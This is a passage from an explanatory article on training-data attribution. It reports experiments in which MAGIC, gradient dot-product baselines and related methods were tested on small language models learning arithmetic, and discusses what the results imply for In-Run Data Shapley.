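In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned a skill from scratch. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on an equal mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The researchers kept 200 add-then-multiply problems for testing, and the larger model learned to solve all of them.

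The calculation failed for the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, with nearly 45 percent of the scores infinite or undefined. The slope that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. At 0.4 percent, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, while the largest number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Higher numerical precision alone probably wouldn't have fixed the predictions. An enormous slope means a tiny early change would have grown very fast if the straight-line approximation had continued to hold. In a real rerun, the two models' losses can't move that far apart, so the approximation fails long before the end. The slope may therefore be exactly right for an infinitesimal change but useless for predicting the effect of removing a text.

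Limiting the size of the slope during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives. Their LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish a weak correlation from none but enough to rule out accuracy close to MAGIC's in the earlier tests.

The researchers then tried short windows of training. Each window started from a saved checkpoint of the 152-million-parameter model and ran for 100 more steps on new text, and they scored only the 512-token blocks used in those steps. To test the scores, they repeated each window 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1 percent of its blocks.

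| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

MAGIC was least accurate just as the skill was appearing. Before then, it predicted changes in the loss almost perfectly, although the model couldn't solve a single test problem.

Windows for the smaller model show how quickly the accuracy can disappear:

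| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

A window with 64 blocks per step scored only 0.08. Smaller batches usually came with more steps, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The full run had both disadvantages, with 64 blocks per step and more than 30,000 steps. But Chen and colleagues' image classifier stayed accurate over 2,000 steps, so the limit isn't a fixed number of steps. It also depends on the model, the optimizer and the smoothness of training.

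Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also scored the blocks with a plain gradient dot product at the checkpoint where each window began. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows for the smaller model. In two windows for the larger model, it was 0.13 and 0.21. MAGIC's LDS was 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retrained models. The dot product's rankings hardly predicted the results of retraining, although they looked plausible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful.

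This baseline had no inverse Hessian and used the checkpoint before the window, whereas an influence function would use the one at the end. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about influence functions in general. The researchers had planned to test TrackStar and SOURCE, but could not compute scores for either within their computing budget.

### Rankings that don't carry over

Even accurate scores for one run may not help with the next. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant under Adam's square root. The Spearman correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, and the most influential 5 percent of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

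The synthetic data may make this result more extreme. Each block of worked examples contains about five short arithmetic problems of the same kind, so which of two blocks helps more may depend mostly on the model's state at that step. A real corpus also contains garbled pages and rare facts, and the differences between these and other text could persist across runs.

Patterns in the scores for whole families of data did carry over to retraining. The next table compares scores and retraining results for the larger model, both starting from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems. The middle columns show a family's share of the most helpful or most harmful 5 percent of blocks, divided by its share of the data, so chance would give 1. The last column shows how many test problems the model solved after eight epochs of training with 3,200 blocks of that family removed, averaged over three seeds.

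| Family | Among most helpful | Among most harmful | Solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Separate arithmetic facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Computer code | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Written instructions | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

Worked examples were common among both the highest and lowest scores, and their average score was close to zero. Yet without them the model never learned to solve the test problems. As with the duplicate violin sentences, other worked examples can substitute for any one block, but not once all of them are removed. Adding up scores from a 100-step window wouldn't reveal that the model needs some of them.

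Worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write out an answer. The removals weren't fully equivalent either, because 3,200 blocks made up a whole arithmetic family but only a quarter of the web text. Removing web text also raised the proportion of arithmetic in the training data, which could explain why it appeared to help.

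### What carries over to In-Run Data Shapley

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested In-Run Data Shapley, so their results apply to it only where it shares a calculation or an assumption with the methods they did test.

An in-run value never carries a text's effect through later training steps, so it can't overflow or accumulate errors the way MAGIC's slope did. This also means it doesn't estimate how the final model would differ without the text.

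The optimizer problem does carry over. The original formula ignores the separate step size that Adam uses for each parameter, and Ding and colleagues showed that this matters even for a single update. Their correction takes little extra computation, so there is no strong reason to use the original formula on a model trained with Adam. The corrected formula still leaves out the part of a text's effect that momentum carries into later updates.

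The plain dot product's failure suggests that first-order in-run values may fail too, since they use the same product but compute it at the step that used the text. Within a 100-step window, the in-run gradients would be more up to date, but they would still ignore later training, and without the correction for Adam they would also be wrongly scaled. The experiment doesn't show whether the baseline failed because of outdated gradients, ignoring later training, or wrong scaling, so in-run values might do considerably better or hardly better at all.

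Individual in-run values probably don't transfer well between runs either, since two identical texts can get different values depending on where they fall in the data order. Totals for a domain, or for a large group of low-valued texts, are more likely to transfer. The filtering result on the Pile is consistent with this, since it didn't require the values to rank any particular pair of texts correctly.
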